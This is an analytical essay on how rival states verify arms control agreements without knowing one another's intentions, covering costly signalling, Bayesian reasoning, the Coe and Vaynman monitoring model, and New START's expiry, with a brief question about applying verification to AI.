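# Verifying arms control agreements when states cannot know one another's intentions

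## Arms control between rivals: capabilities, intentions and compliance

Arms control is military cooperation between states that are enemies or may become enemies. Each side accepts limits on the number, type, location or use of its weapons and expects restraint in return. Each side then has to judge whether the other is complying, which is called verification. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including the Treaty of Versailles, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. That is a small number for three centuries, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states in the same period.

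States hold off from signing arms control agreements because governments can often develop new weapons in secret, and a state that honours a limit while its rival secretly breaks it can end up worse off than if it had never signed. It is harder to explain why bitter rivals sign at all.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 10 September 1987, senior officials briefed President Reagan on the unsettled points of the draft. How to ensure compliance topped the list, and the officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's troubles at home, and Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders had similar doubts about American plans. The two governments signed the treaty that December with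 these doubts unresolved.

Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped. She argues that a state confident of its rival's restraint can rely on informal understandings without inspectors, while a state certain that its rival will cheat signs nothing. A treaty with intrusive monitoring becomes attractive when a government that used to expect cheating is no longer sure. The government now sees some chance of a real bargain, but it still distrusts its rival enough to want inspections in case nothing has changed.

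The same events have a less paradoxical reading. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that most experts see the treaties of those years as a result of better relations between the superpowers, which had begun to improve before the negotiations did. The two readings are more compatible than they seem, because American officials in 1987 found the Soviet government more promising than the last one but still did not trust it.

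The economist Thomas Schelling had made the general point a generation earlier in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960). He wrote that the superpowers' common interest in avoiding war "does not depend on trust and good faith", and that pretending to trust each other might even make that interest harder to see. His example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. Neither side had signed an agreement or gained any right to inspect, so neither could be sure that the other had stopped. He thought each side refrained from testing partly because it expected the other to resume if it did so itself.

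### Intention, motive, capability, compliance

The word "trust" covers several different things that one state might want to know about another, so this section uses four narrower terms. An *intention* is what a state plans to do with its power, now (a current intention) or later (a future intention). A *motive* is the aim behind the intention, such as security or expansion. A *capability* is what the state can do with the weapons, materials, facilities and people it has. *Compliance* is staying within the agreed limits, whatever the reason.

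Suppose a treaty allows two neighbours 100 missiles each. One plans to attack in ten years and keeps exactly 100 missiles until then to avoid raising alarm. The other wants only to be left alone, but it fears that its neighbour is hiding missiles, so it secretly builds 20 more than the limit allows. An inspector with full access would correctly find the future aggressor in compliance and the peaceful state in violation, but could not tell from those findings which state is dangerous in the long run.

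States can violate arms control treaties for convenience rather than out of fear or aggression. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles, and it required each superpower to build its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they could not guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Soviet Union chose the site for convenience, and the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. It still broke the treaty, as the Soviet government eventually admitted. American officials could establish the breach from the radar's position and direction alone, though they also had to consider why the Soviet Union had put it there when judging how worried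 to be.

### Monitoring and verification

*Monitoring* is gathering information about the conduct that an agreement limits. *Verification* is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party complies. People often use the words interchangeably, and the difference is easy to miss because the same officials may do both.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), written for members of the US Congress, divides verification into stages. The treaty text comes first because it defines which forces and activities are compliant, and therefore what to look for. Monitoring systems then collect data. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and try to resolve ambiguities, though some usually remain. Political leaders decide whether what remains amounts to a violation and whether it matters. If they find a violation, they must choose a response,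 from requesting an explanation to withdrawing from the treaty. The Research Service describes the leaders' decision as essentially political. Better sensors can reduce the need for judgement, but vague treaty language or incomplete information will still require some.

Podvig and Woolf explain that under the American treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, each state judged the evidence for itself, rather than leaving that decision to an outside body, and took its complaints to a joint commission.

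States get this information in two ways. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, which it uses without the other side's help, such as a satellite that photographs missile silos from orbit. *Cooperative monitoring* requires the inspected state to take part, by providing a list of what it holds or by admitting inspectors. In the first eleven months of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, American teams carried out 16 inspections at Russian sites. The United States and Russia would fly reconnaissance satellites even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence, but inspections take place only while a treaty provides for them.

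Verification also requires less information than intelligence work does. An intelligence service wants to know everything about a rival's forces, including how they perform and how commanders would use them. To verify a limit of 100 missiles, a state only needs to know whether its rival has more than 100. States still need this information when relations are good. The Research Service observed in 2011 that Washington and Moscow might both be more confident than before that the other intended to comply, but that both would still want to monitor each other.

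### Anarchy and the security dilemma

No court above states has the power to enforce its rulings on them, as a court can on a company that breaks a contract. Scholars of international relations call this condition *anarchy*, meaning the absence of a higher authority rather than chaos.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used two simple games to show how anarchy affects states that might gain from restraint. In the Stag Hunt, which he took from Rousseau, hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. The table applies both games to arms and ranks each state's outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

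| Outcome for the state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides limit arms | 1 | 2 |
| It arms while the rival limits | 2 | 1 |
| Both sides arm | 3 | 3 |
| It limits while the rival arms | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but they may still fail to reach it. A state that distrusts its rival will arm to avoid the worst outcome, which is showing restraint while its rival arms. A rival that sees this distrust has more reason to arm too.

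The confidence a state needs in its rival before choosing restraint depends on what it could gain and lose. Let G be what the state gains from mutual restraint compared with arming alone, and let L be what it loses if the rival arms and it does not, compared with both arming. Restraint is the better bet when the probability that the rival will also hold back is greater than L / (L + G). If L is nine times G, the state must be more than 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. If it can discover cheating early and respond, so that L shrinks to the size of G, it need only be more than 50 per cent sure. Jervis similarly argues that a state that can survive being cheated for a while can wait and see what the other does.

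In the Prisoner's Dilemma, G is negative, and no degree of confidence makes restraint the better choice in a single round. Jervis's solution is repeated play. If the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, a player who cheats risks losing the benefits of later cooperation, and each may give up the power to cheat if the other does too.

Governments sometimes overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded in favour of building.

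Anarchy also means that even a government that sincerely wants to keep the peace cannot bind its successors to do so. Leaders and their opportunities change, so a state that knew a rival's present plans perfectly still could not know what the rival would plan later.

The *security dilemma* is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built its own fleet, the British believed it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but that they often overlooked how exposed Germany was to the Royal Navy.

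Scholars disagree about how far the security dilemma explains war. In his later essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis compared it with the view that wars come from aggressive states that nobody deters. He noted that threats and insecurity may have brought on war in 1914, but British conciliation led to war in 1939. Arms control looks more promising if fear is the main problem, since agreed limits can reduce fear on both sides. Jervis thought some agreement was still possible with an aggressor, though less. Even in the Second World War, the belligerents refrained from using poison gas.

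### What states want from arms control

As Vaynman recounts, Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely accepted statement of arms control's purpose in 1961, which was to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. These aims can conflict. Schelling warned in his 1960 essay that arms control might cost more money than it saved, because the safest arrangement could require both sides to build forces that would survive a surprise attack. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) adds another purpose, gaining an advantage over the rival. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave the United States a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage, while an American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific gave Japan an advantage in waters closer to Japan.

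Maurer's main case is the ABM Treaty, which American officials supported for incompatible reasons. Officials in the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to limit missile defences because they thought such defences would upset the nuclear balance. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy thought missile defence was an American strength. They came to support strict limits when Congress looked unwilling to pay for a large system, so that the Soviet Union could not build one either, and officials who shared their view insisted on a clause that would let the United States withdraw later. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wanted "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". A Soviet analyst who had read all their private papers would have found no single American intention behind the treaty, but could still have counted American missile-defence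 sites.

### The questions that remain

The limits that produced much of this experience lapsed when New START expired in February 2026. On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), a commentary from a European think tank, calls the language of the agreement modest and non-committal.

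In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence, which the White House said would begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also plan a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026) do not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive rules for AI, and a former White House official in the same article suggests that the relationship may support little more than it has already produced. A warning channel limits nothing, so the two governments can set one up without solving the hard part of verification, which they would have to address if they agreed to limit AI.

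Whether rivals could rely on such limits depends first on whether agreements in general can work when states do not know one another's intentions. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm. If that conclusion is too strong, what do states observe through verification in place of intentions, and how much must they observe before they can safely hold back? Can the same method work for the specialised chips that run AI, the long computations that produce new AI models, and AI in weapons?

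## What states can learn about one another's intentions

Rosato defines intentions fairly narrowly, as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. His position, which he calls intentions pessimism, is that great powers can "rarely if ever be confident" that their peers mean them no harm. He made his case in the article on inscrutable intentions, condensed it in the Belfer Center policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, and defended it at book length in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021).

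### Rosato's case

Rosato argues that a state rarely gets first-hand information about a rival's current intentions, because only a few people in any government know what it plans to do about a major rival. Those people prefer secrecy, seldom have to explain themselves and can mislead anyone who asks. He thinks this is true even of open democracies such as the United States. A state therefore has to rely on second-hand evidence: what the rival declares, what its interests seem to be and how it acts.

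Irfan (2023), reviewing *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, notes that great powers publish grand strategies, defence reports and even military doctrines. But a state that plans aggression has a reason to sound peaceful to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may want to sound fierce to deter attack. Either kind of state might therefore make peaceful or threatening statements. Even establishing what a government has declared can be difficult. David Kang and two co-authors recently inferred China's aims from its official statements, and in the letters that followed, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, disagree about the method. Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms that Beijing usually uses when it criticises Washington.

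Rosato thinks interests are no better a guide to intentions. Historians with open archives still argue over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination in Europe. Even knowing a state's motive would not reveal its intentions, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. He also does not accept that a shared ideology or democratic government makes peaceful intentions likely. Germany, which he counts as a liberal power, fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War, and elected leaders can use their authority and privileged information to win over a reluctant public.

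That leaves actions, and here the Belfer Center brief covers four kinds:

- Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because cuts may leave them vulnerable and make them look irresolute.
- Buying defensive weapons proves little when states cannot agree which weapons are defensive, as they could not at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. A great power also has several missions and needs a mix.
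- Joining an institution such as the League of Nations or the United Nations costs a powerful state little, since nobody can force it to obey the rules.
- Past conduct is a guide only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances at home and abroad.

Rosato's claim that the major security institutions did not require members to renounce force explicitly is hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, which commits members to refrain from the threat or use of force. His point about enforcement still holds, because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. The point about arms cuts concerns how often such evidence appears. It leaves open how strong the evidence would be if a state did make a deep cut.

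Future intentions are even harder to know than present ones, because a new leader or a shift in power, technology or alliances can overturn today's plans. Suppose, for illustration, that a government is certain its rival is benign today, but that each new leader has a one-in-five chance of being hostile. The chance that the next three leaders are all benign is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

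Rosato tests the theory on cases chosen to favour his opponents, in which great powers supposedly trusted each other: Germany and Russia under Bismarck; Britain and the United States around 1900; France and Germany, and Japan and the United States, in the 1920s; and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds acute uncertainty and continued competition for security in all of them. Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face this dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

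### No certainty, no confidence, no information

"States cannot know one another's intentions" can mean at least three things, and writers on both sides slide between them.

The weakest version of the claim that states cannot know one another's intentions is John Mearsheimer's, which is that they cannot be certain. His theory, offensive realism, holds that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure what others plan. Hardly anyone disputes the premise, but his conclusion is more contentious. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) reports that he concludes decision-makers must "assume the worst" about adversaries. Lack of certainty alone does not justify that conclusion, since even a government that is 95 per cent sure of its neighbour's intentions lacks certainty. He also needs the premise that a mistake could be fatal and that no higher authority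 would come to the rescue.

Rosato defends the stronger claim that states cannot be confident. It is a claim about degree, and evidence could in principle refute it.

The strongest version of this view is that states learn nothing about one another's intentions, so a government's estimate should be the same after years of watching as it was before. Rosato does not quite say this. He calls the evidence from institutions "scant" and says that behaviour offers no reliable basis for judgement, but both claims allow that such evidence is worth something. He comes close when he argues that second-hand evidence fits both benign and malign aims. But evidence can fit two hypotheses and still favour one of them, just as a wet pavement is consistent with both rain and a burst pipe but usually suggests rain.

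### What a costly signal is worth

Rosato's critics base their argument on that gap. Four of them answered him in the journal that had published his article (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence*), and two, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, had helped to develop the theory of costly signals. In that theory, an observer should ignore a costless act because benign and hostile states can both perform it. An act is costly if it uses up resources the state cannot recover or limits what the state can do later. Some costly acts, such as giving up the forces needed for an invasion, are tolerable for a state that never planned to invade but ruinous for one that did. In the ideal case, only a benign state would be willing to perform the act.

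Real signals fall short of the ideal, and Bayes' rule gives their value. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a rival is benign or hostile. Benign states perform a certain act 80 per cent of the time and hostile ones 30 per cent of the time, and the rival performs it. Then:

P(benign | act) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

Out of 100 such rivals, 40 benign ones and 15 hostile ones would act, so 40 of the 55 that act, or about 73 per cent, are benign. Of the 45 that decline to act, 10 are benign, or about 22 per cent. Either way, the observer learns something but is still far from sure.

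Pessimists and optimists disagree mostly about the numbers that go into this formula. Rosato's claim that hostile states have every reason to look peaceful amounts to raising the 30 per cent, and his claim that peaceful great powers dare not disarm amounts to lowering the 80. If benign states performed the act only 40 per cent of the time, seeing it would raise the estimate from 50 to 57 per cent. If the two rates were equal, the observer would learn nothing from the act.

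In his chapter *Against Optimism*, Rosato rejects the argument that several weak clues can add up to a dependable one. Under the formula, three acts like the one above would raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 95 per cent if they were independent. But a hostile government that has decided to deceive will probably stage all three, so the second and third add much less than independent acts would. Rosato seems right that clues from a strategic opponent do not simply accumulate, though only a very disciplined deceiver could make them worthless.

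Whether 73 per cent is enough depends on what the observer stands to lose by being wrong. In his Foreign Affairs essay *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) thinks it is worth asking whether a state is greedy or insecure, even without a confident answer, because deterrence is the usual remedy for a greedy state, while an insecure state raises the security dilemma. He also recalls his 1995 argument that cooperation and even one-sided restraint can be a state's best options in an insecure world. His example is the ABM Treaty, which protected each superpower's ability to retaliate.

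### Montgomery's conditions, and two readings of Gorbachev

A cautious government will hesitate to prove its good faith in a way that exposes it to attack. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) works out when a state can do so without that risk, based on whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones and whether attack or defence has the advantage.

Montgomery argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering its security only when offensive and defensive forces look different and neither has the advantage. Scholars had usually thought reassurance easiest when the forces look different and defence has the advantage. Montgomery replies that even greedy states then choose defensive forces, so a benign state has to make very large concessions to stand out. If offence has the advantage, giving up offensive forces is dangerous. Montgomery is defending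 the optimists, but by limiting safe reassurance to such narrow circumstances concedes a good deal to Rosato.

Montgomery illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policy. By Montgomery's logic, Gorbachev's small offers should have achieved little and his large, risky ones should have changed minds. The American record on Gorbachev fits that fairly well. By Yarhi-Milo's account, Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 were not costly enough to count as signals. Then he accepted lopsided reductions in the INF Treaty, began pulling troops out of Afghanistan, and in December 1988 announced a substantial unilateral cut in Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe.

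Rosato reads the same years differently, arguing in his chapter *The End of the Cold War* that neither superpower came close to trusting the other. In his view, the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to, while the United States carried on. If that is right, the cuts revealed little about Soviet aims, since a bankrupt aggressor would have made them too. Irfan objects that a state too poor to compete may no longer be a great power, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence for a theory about great powers.

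Poverty is a good explanation for Soviet tank cuts, but it doesn't explain as well the domestic reforms that Gorbachev proposed in 1988. These included competitive elections with secret ballots, which saved no money and threatened his party's hold on power. American leaders gave the reforms great weight. The best evidence for whether the Soviet Union cut its forces because of poverty or because its intentions had changed therefore comes largely from outside arms policy. That evidence also concerned only one leader, and his successors could have different intentions.

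### How governments actually judge

Yarhi-Milo studied what observers infer in practice, rather than what theories of signalling say they ought to infer, and did not try to establish whether the observers were right. She compared American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term with British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews. For each case she checked whether assessments changed with the rival's arsenal or costly behaviour, and which evidence officials cited to explain their assessments.

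Leaders who saw the same act often disagreed about what it meant. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist, as Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, had already concluded from Soviet conduct in Africa. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. In Reagan's cabinet, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, acknowledged that Gorbachev had conceded exactly the missile treaty Reagan wanted, but saw no sign in it that Moscow had given up its long-term designs. In Bayesian terms, Weinberger seems to have thought a hostile Soviet Union was just as likely to make the concession as a benign one. Someone who believes that can watch concessions for years without changing his mind, and Weinberger did not change his even after leaving office.

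Leaders also gave great weight to personal impressions, which are nearly worthless as evidence under the theory of costly signals. Reagan attributed his change of mind partly to the friendship he felt with Gorbachev after four summits. Neville Chamberlain came home from meeting Hitler in September 1938 convinced that he had met "a man who could be relied upon". Sir Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office had reached a much grimmer view of Hitler by 1934, partly from Hitler's own writings and speeches, which also count for little under that theory.

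Intelligence services instead inferred plans from arsenals, which they know how to count. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff judged from the pace of rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American intelligence revised its view of Soviet aims only in mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had revised theirs. Yarhi-Milo finds the method circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

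She concludes that leaders did not simply assume the worst from the rival's armaments, as Mearsheimer says they should, and did not respond to costly signals as signaling theory predicts. Her cases all involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, because records from the other side are too thin, so nobody knows whether Soviet leaders judged American intentions any better.

*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) stud ​ies nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and compares what American policymakers believed with what the Soviet government intended.

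| Kind of signal | American policymakers misjudged | American policymakers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control | Proposal of 10 May 1955 | SALT I and SALT II, the arms limitation talks of the 1970s |
| Troop cuts | 1956 | 1960, 1988 |
| De-escalation | Austrian State Treaty (1955), Basic Principles Agreement (1972) | Helsinki accords (1975) |

Only five of the nine judgements were correct, although the sample is small and Bowen chose the cases to test a theory. He argues that policymakers believe a signal when the leader who sends it risks his own position by defying his army or his political elite. Policymakers sometimes look for more ordinary evidence. For example, when President Nixon and his chief arms negotiator discussed in March 1972 whether the Soviet delegates were serious, the negotiator reported that they were drinking less.

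### Accepting inspections as a signal

Scholars count arms control among the costly signals because a treaty constrains the states that sign it. Yarhi-Milo reports the scholarly view that an agreement reassures most when it limits offensive forces, observers can tell those forces from defensive ones, and verification is effective. A state that means to break a limit has more to lose from admitting inspectors than one that means to keep it, so agreeing to inspections ought to be some evidence of a state's intentions.

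It matters what the information is about. Suppose an observer divides possible rivals into three types and assigns invented probabilities to each.

| Type of rival | Probability beforehand | Chance that it accepts inspections | Probability after it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile plans | 50% | 80% | 64% |
| Hostile, but willing to keep to this limit for now | 25% | 80% | 32% |
| Hostile, and planning to break this limit | 25% | 10% | 4% |

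When a rival accepts inspections, the probability that it plans to cheat falls from 25 per cent to 4 per cent. The probability that it is hostile in the long run falls only from 50 per cent to 36 per cent, because a patient aggressor can admit inspectors with little disruption to its plans.

American reactions in 1987 were roughly in line with this. Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles did much to make Reagan and Shultz start rethinking their views, but neither yet expected a real change in Soviet aims. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and domestic reforms persuaded them the following year. American intelligence agencies, meanwhile, regarded Soviet arms control as a ploy to weaken Western support for new weapons. Refusal of inspections is harder to interpret than acceptance, because a state that intends to respect a limit may still fear what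 else inspectors would see.

States can badly misjudge one another's long-term aims when they infer them from arms control. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he doubted Germany would commit aggression against Britain unless it went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of its fleet relative to the Royal Navy. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, about six weeks after German troops marched into Prague.

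## The argument that unknowable intentions defeat agreements

A sceptic might draw a general lesson from mistakes like Henderson's:

1. A state cannot know whether a rival intends to comply with an agreement.
2. An agreement is safe only if the rival intends to comply.
3. Verification does not reveal intentions.
4. So no agreement with a rival is safe.

Few people argue outright that unknowable intentions defeat agreements, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies a similar argument in older work on the security dilemma, in which fear that a rival will cheat can be enough to make a state arm.

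The conclusion is slightly too strong for the premises. A government that does not know whether its rival intends to comply can conclude only that the agreement may be unsafe, not that it is. This will not reassure anyone deciding whether to sign, so the weaker claim that no state can know an agreement with a rival to be safe still needs an answer.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true if knowing means being certain. Rosato claims that states cannot even be confident of one another's intentions, but he was writing about plans to use force years ahead. Whether a rival intends to respect one limit on one weapon is a narrower question. In the earlier invented example, a rival's acceptance of inspections lowered the estimated chance that it planned to cheat from 25 per cent to 4 per cent, which still left some doubt. Real governments will rarely learn so much from one act.

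Premise 3 is mostly true as well, as the earlier example of the two neighbours and their 100 missiles showed.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where "intends to comply" can mean two things. If it means that the rival would keep to the limit even if nobody were watching, premise 2 is false, because a government that wants to cheat may still comply for fear of the consequences. Similarly, a bank can lend against a house without knowing whether the borrower is honest, as long as it knows that the borrower would lose the house by defaulting.

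Alternatively, the phrase might mean that the rival plans to comply given the monitoring and penalties it faces. Premise 2 is more plausible on this reading, but premises 1 and 3 are weaker. If a state knows that it would probably catch a rival cheating, and that cheating would leave the rival worse off, it has some evidence of what a calculating rival plans to do. The argument looks sound only if readers take the phrase in the first sense for premises 1 and 3 and in the second sense for premise 2.

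Even on the second reading, premise 2 requires too much. Suppose an agreement limits a rival to 100 missiles and it secretly keeps 105. The rival has deliberately broken the agreement, but if the five extra missiles make no difference to the military balance, the other state is about as safe as before.

### When cheating does not pay

Coe and Vaynman express the objection to premise 2 as a calculation. They ask why the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its output, when rivals could in principle negotiate the same settlements and save the money. They argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this spending, because a state can usually prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. With enough monitoring, they write, "there is no need for trust", and it does not matter whether either side wants to overturn the existing order.

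In their model, a monitoring state and an arming state divide something they both want, such as territory or influence. In each period the monitor either offers a division or takes a costly action, which could be war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The arming state can secretly invest in a weapon that would force the monitor to make better offers. The monitor's intelligence sometimes misses this investment but never produces a false alarm.

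Without a deal, the arming state invests in arms whenever it can. The monitor then either tolerates this or responds with war or counter-arming, and both outcomes waste resources. In a deal, the arming state holds back in return for better offers from the monitor, which stop if the monitor catches it cheating.

Proposition 2 of the article gives the condition under which such a deal can last when the monitor has only its own intelligence to rely on, with no inspectors and no declarations:

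δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The table explains each symbol and gives it an invented value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff next period counts compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an investment that has not yet produced the weapon | to be found |
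| k | Cost of one period's investment | 0.1 |
| W | Value of the future to the arming state once it has the weapon | 7 or 8 |
| V | Value of the future to the arming state if the deal collapses | 3.4 |
| S | Surplus, or what the two states together gain from the deal | 1 |

The whole prize is worth 1 in each period. Each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so holding the prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. Without a deal, the monitor ends up with 5.6 and the arming state with 3.4. Conflict destroys the remaining 1, which is the surplus a deal would save.

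The right-hand side of the condition is the temptation to cheat. The investment costs 0.1, and with a probability of 0.2 the arming state receives 7 rather than 3.4 one period later. So the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3.4), or 0.548.

The left-hand side is the arming state's expected loss from cheating. The monitor can offer at most the surplus as a reward for compliance, because it would be better off without the deal if it offered more. The arming state loses that reward if it gets the weapon, which everyone can then see in the model, or if it fails and the monitor detects the attempt. Its expected loss is therefore 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1, or 0.18 + 0.72τ.

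τ must be at least about 0.51 for the loss to match the temptation. If the weapon were worth 8 instead of 7, the temptation would rise to 0.728 and τ would have to be at least about 0.76.

Suppose there are 100 attempts at cheating, each lasting one period, with W at 7 and τ at 0.51. A state that complies and receives the whole surplus has a future worth 4.4. Twenty of the attempts succeed, and each gains the state 2.6 more than complying would. The monitor detects about 41 of the 80 that fail, and the state loses the surplus of 1 each time. After discounting for the one-period delay, the gains come to 46.8 and the losses to 36.8, and the attempts themselves use up another 10. The state therefore breaks even by cheating, and it would lose with any better monitoring.

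The arming state in this example wants the weapon, would use it to extract concessions and would start building it as soon as its odds of avoiding detection improved. It still complies because the monitor is likely enough to catch it, so premise 2 is false on its first reading.

The monitor also gains more from the deal when its intelligence is better. If its chance of detecting cheating is 0.51, it must give the other side the entire surplus to stop it from cheating, so the monitor gains nothing. If detection were certain, about 61 per cent of the surplus would be enough.

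Coe and Vaynman explain what makes the condition hard to meet. A secret programme would succeed sooner in a state with advanced nuclear technology, so λ is higher and rivals need to watch that state more closely. A ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden weapons shift the balance more when nobody else has any. Warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because they are large and do not look like anything civilian. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

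### What the monitor still has to judge

The monitor in this model does not need to know whether its rival is benign, but Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know every value in the condition and that only the secret investment is hidden. Real governments have to estimate how quickly a rival could build a weapon, how much it would gain, and how much it would mind losing the deal.

Misjudging how much a rival values a weapon could be serious. Suppose the monitor thinks the weapon is worth 7 to its rival and settles for a detection chance of 0.51, but the weapon is really worth 8. The rival then does better by cheating, and if it keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught, it will succeed about one time in three.

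A cautious monitor can make up for some of its ignorance by monitoring well enough to reach a detection chance of 0.76, which deters both kinds of rival. But if the weapon is worth 9, the required detection chance is slightly above 1, so no amount of monitoring is enough. Coe and Vaynman largely avoid this by assuming that periods are short, so that a cheat makes little progress before the monitor can react. On that assumption, a deal is possible at any level of temptation as long as monitoring can be good enough and gives the monitor no military advantage. The example breaks down at 9 because its one-in-five chance of success per period is rather high for that assumption. A weapon that a state could finish before anyone responded would raise the same problem in practice.

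Part of W depends on capability, and the monitor can estimate that part from the military balance. The rest depends on why the rival wants the weapon, so the calculation still requires some judgement about the rival's aims. But instead of predicting whether the rival will cheat, a government can estimate an upper bound on how much the rival could gain by cheating.

A sceptic may still worry that a rival that complies today will change its mind later. In the model, a new leader who faces the same odds as the last one has the same reason to comply, so a change of leader matters only if it changes the odds or leads the state to abandon the deal openly. New START's breakdown was closer to open abandonment. The two sides had been making 18 inspection visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Nukes Without Limits?*, but the visits stopped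 during it and never restarted. Russia then formally suspended inspections in 2022 and its participation in the treaty in 2023. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Putin offered to keep observing the limits but did not offer to resume inspections.

When Russia suspended New START, the United States knew at once, but it lost information about Russian forces from then on. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty negotiations, told CFR that without inspections, intelligence estimates will widen into a range of possibilities and commanders will probably ask for more weapons. A state that relies on an agreement therefore needs to be able to cope if its rival walks out, and better monitoring while the treaty is in force does not give it that ability.

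The response to cheating may also fail. The condition above assumes that detection ends the deal automatically, but in reality a government has to decide to act. If a monitor detects 75 per cent of failed attempts and its government acts on half of those, a failed attempt ends the deal about 38 per cent of the time, well below the 51 per cent needed to deter cheating.

When a state lets a monitor inside, the monitor's intentions also come into doubt. The inspected state has to worry that the other side will use what it learns to attack or outbuild it. Coe and Vaynman think this danger is the main reason that arms control is so rare.

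### Rivals that do not want restraint

Everything so far assumes that both states would gain from a deal. If they would gain very little, the surplus S is close to zero and the calculation no longer supports a deal. In the example, cutting S from 1 to 0.5 rules out a deal even with perfect detection.

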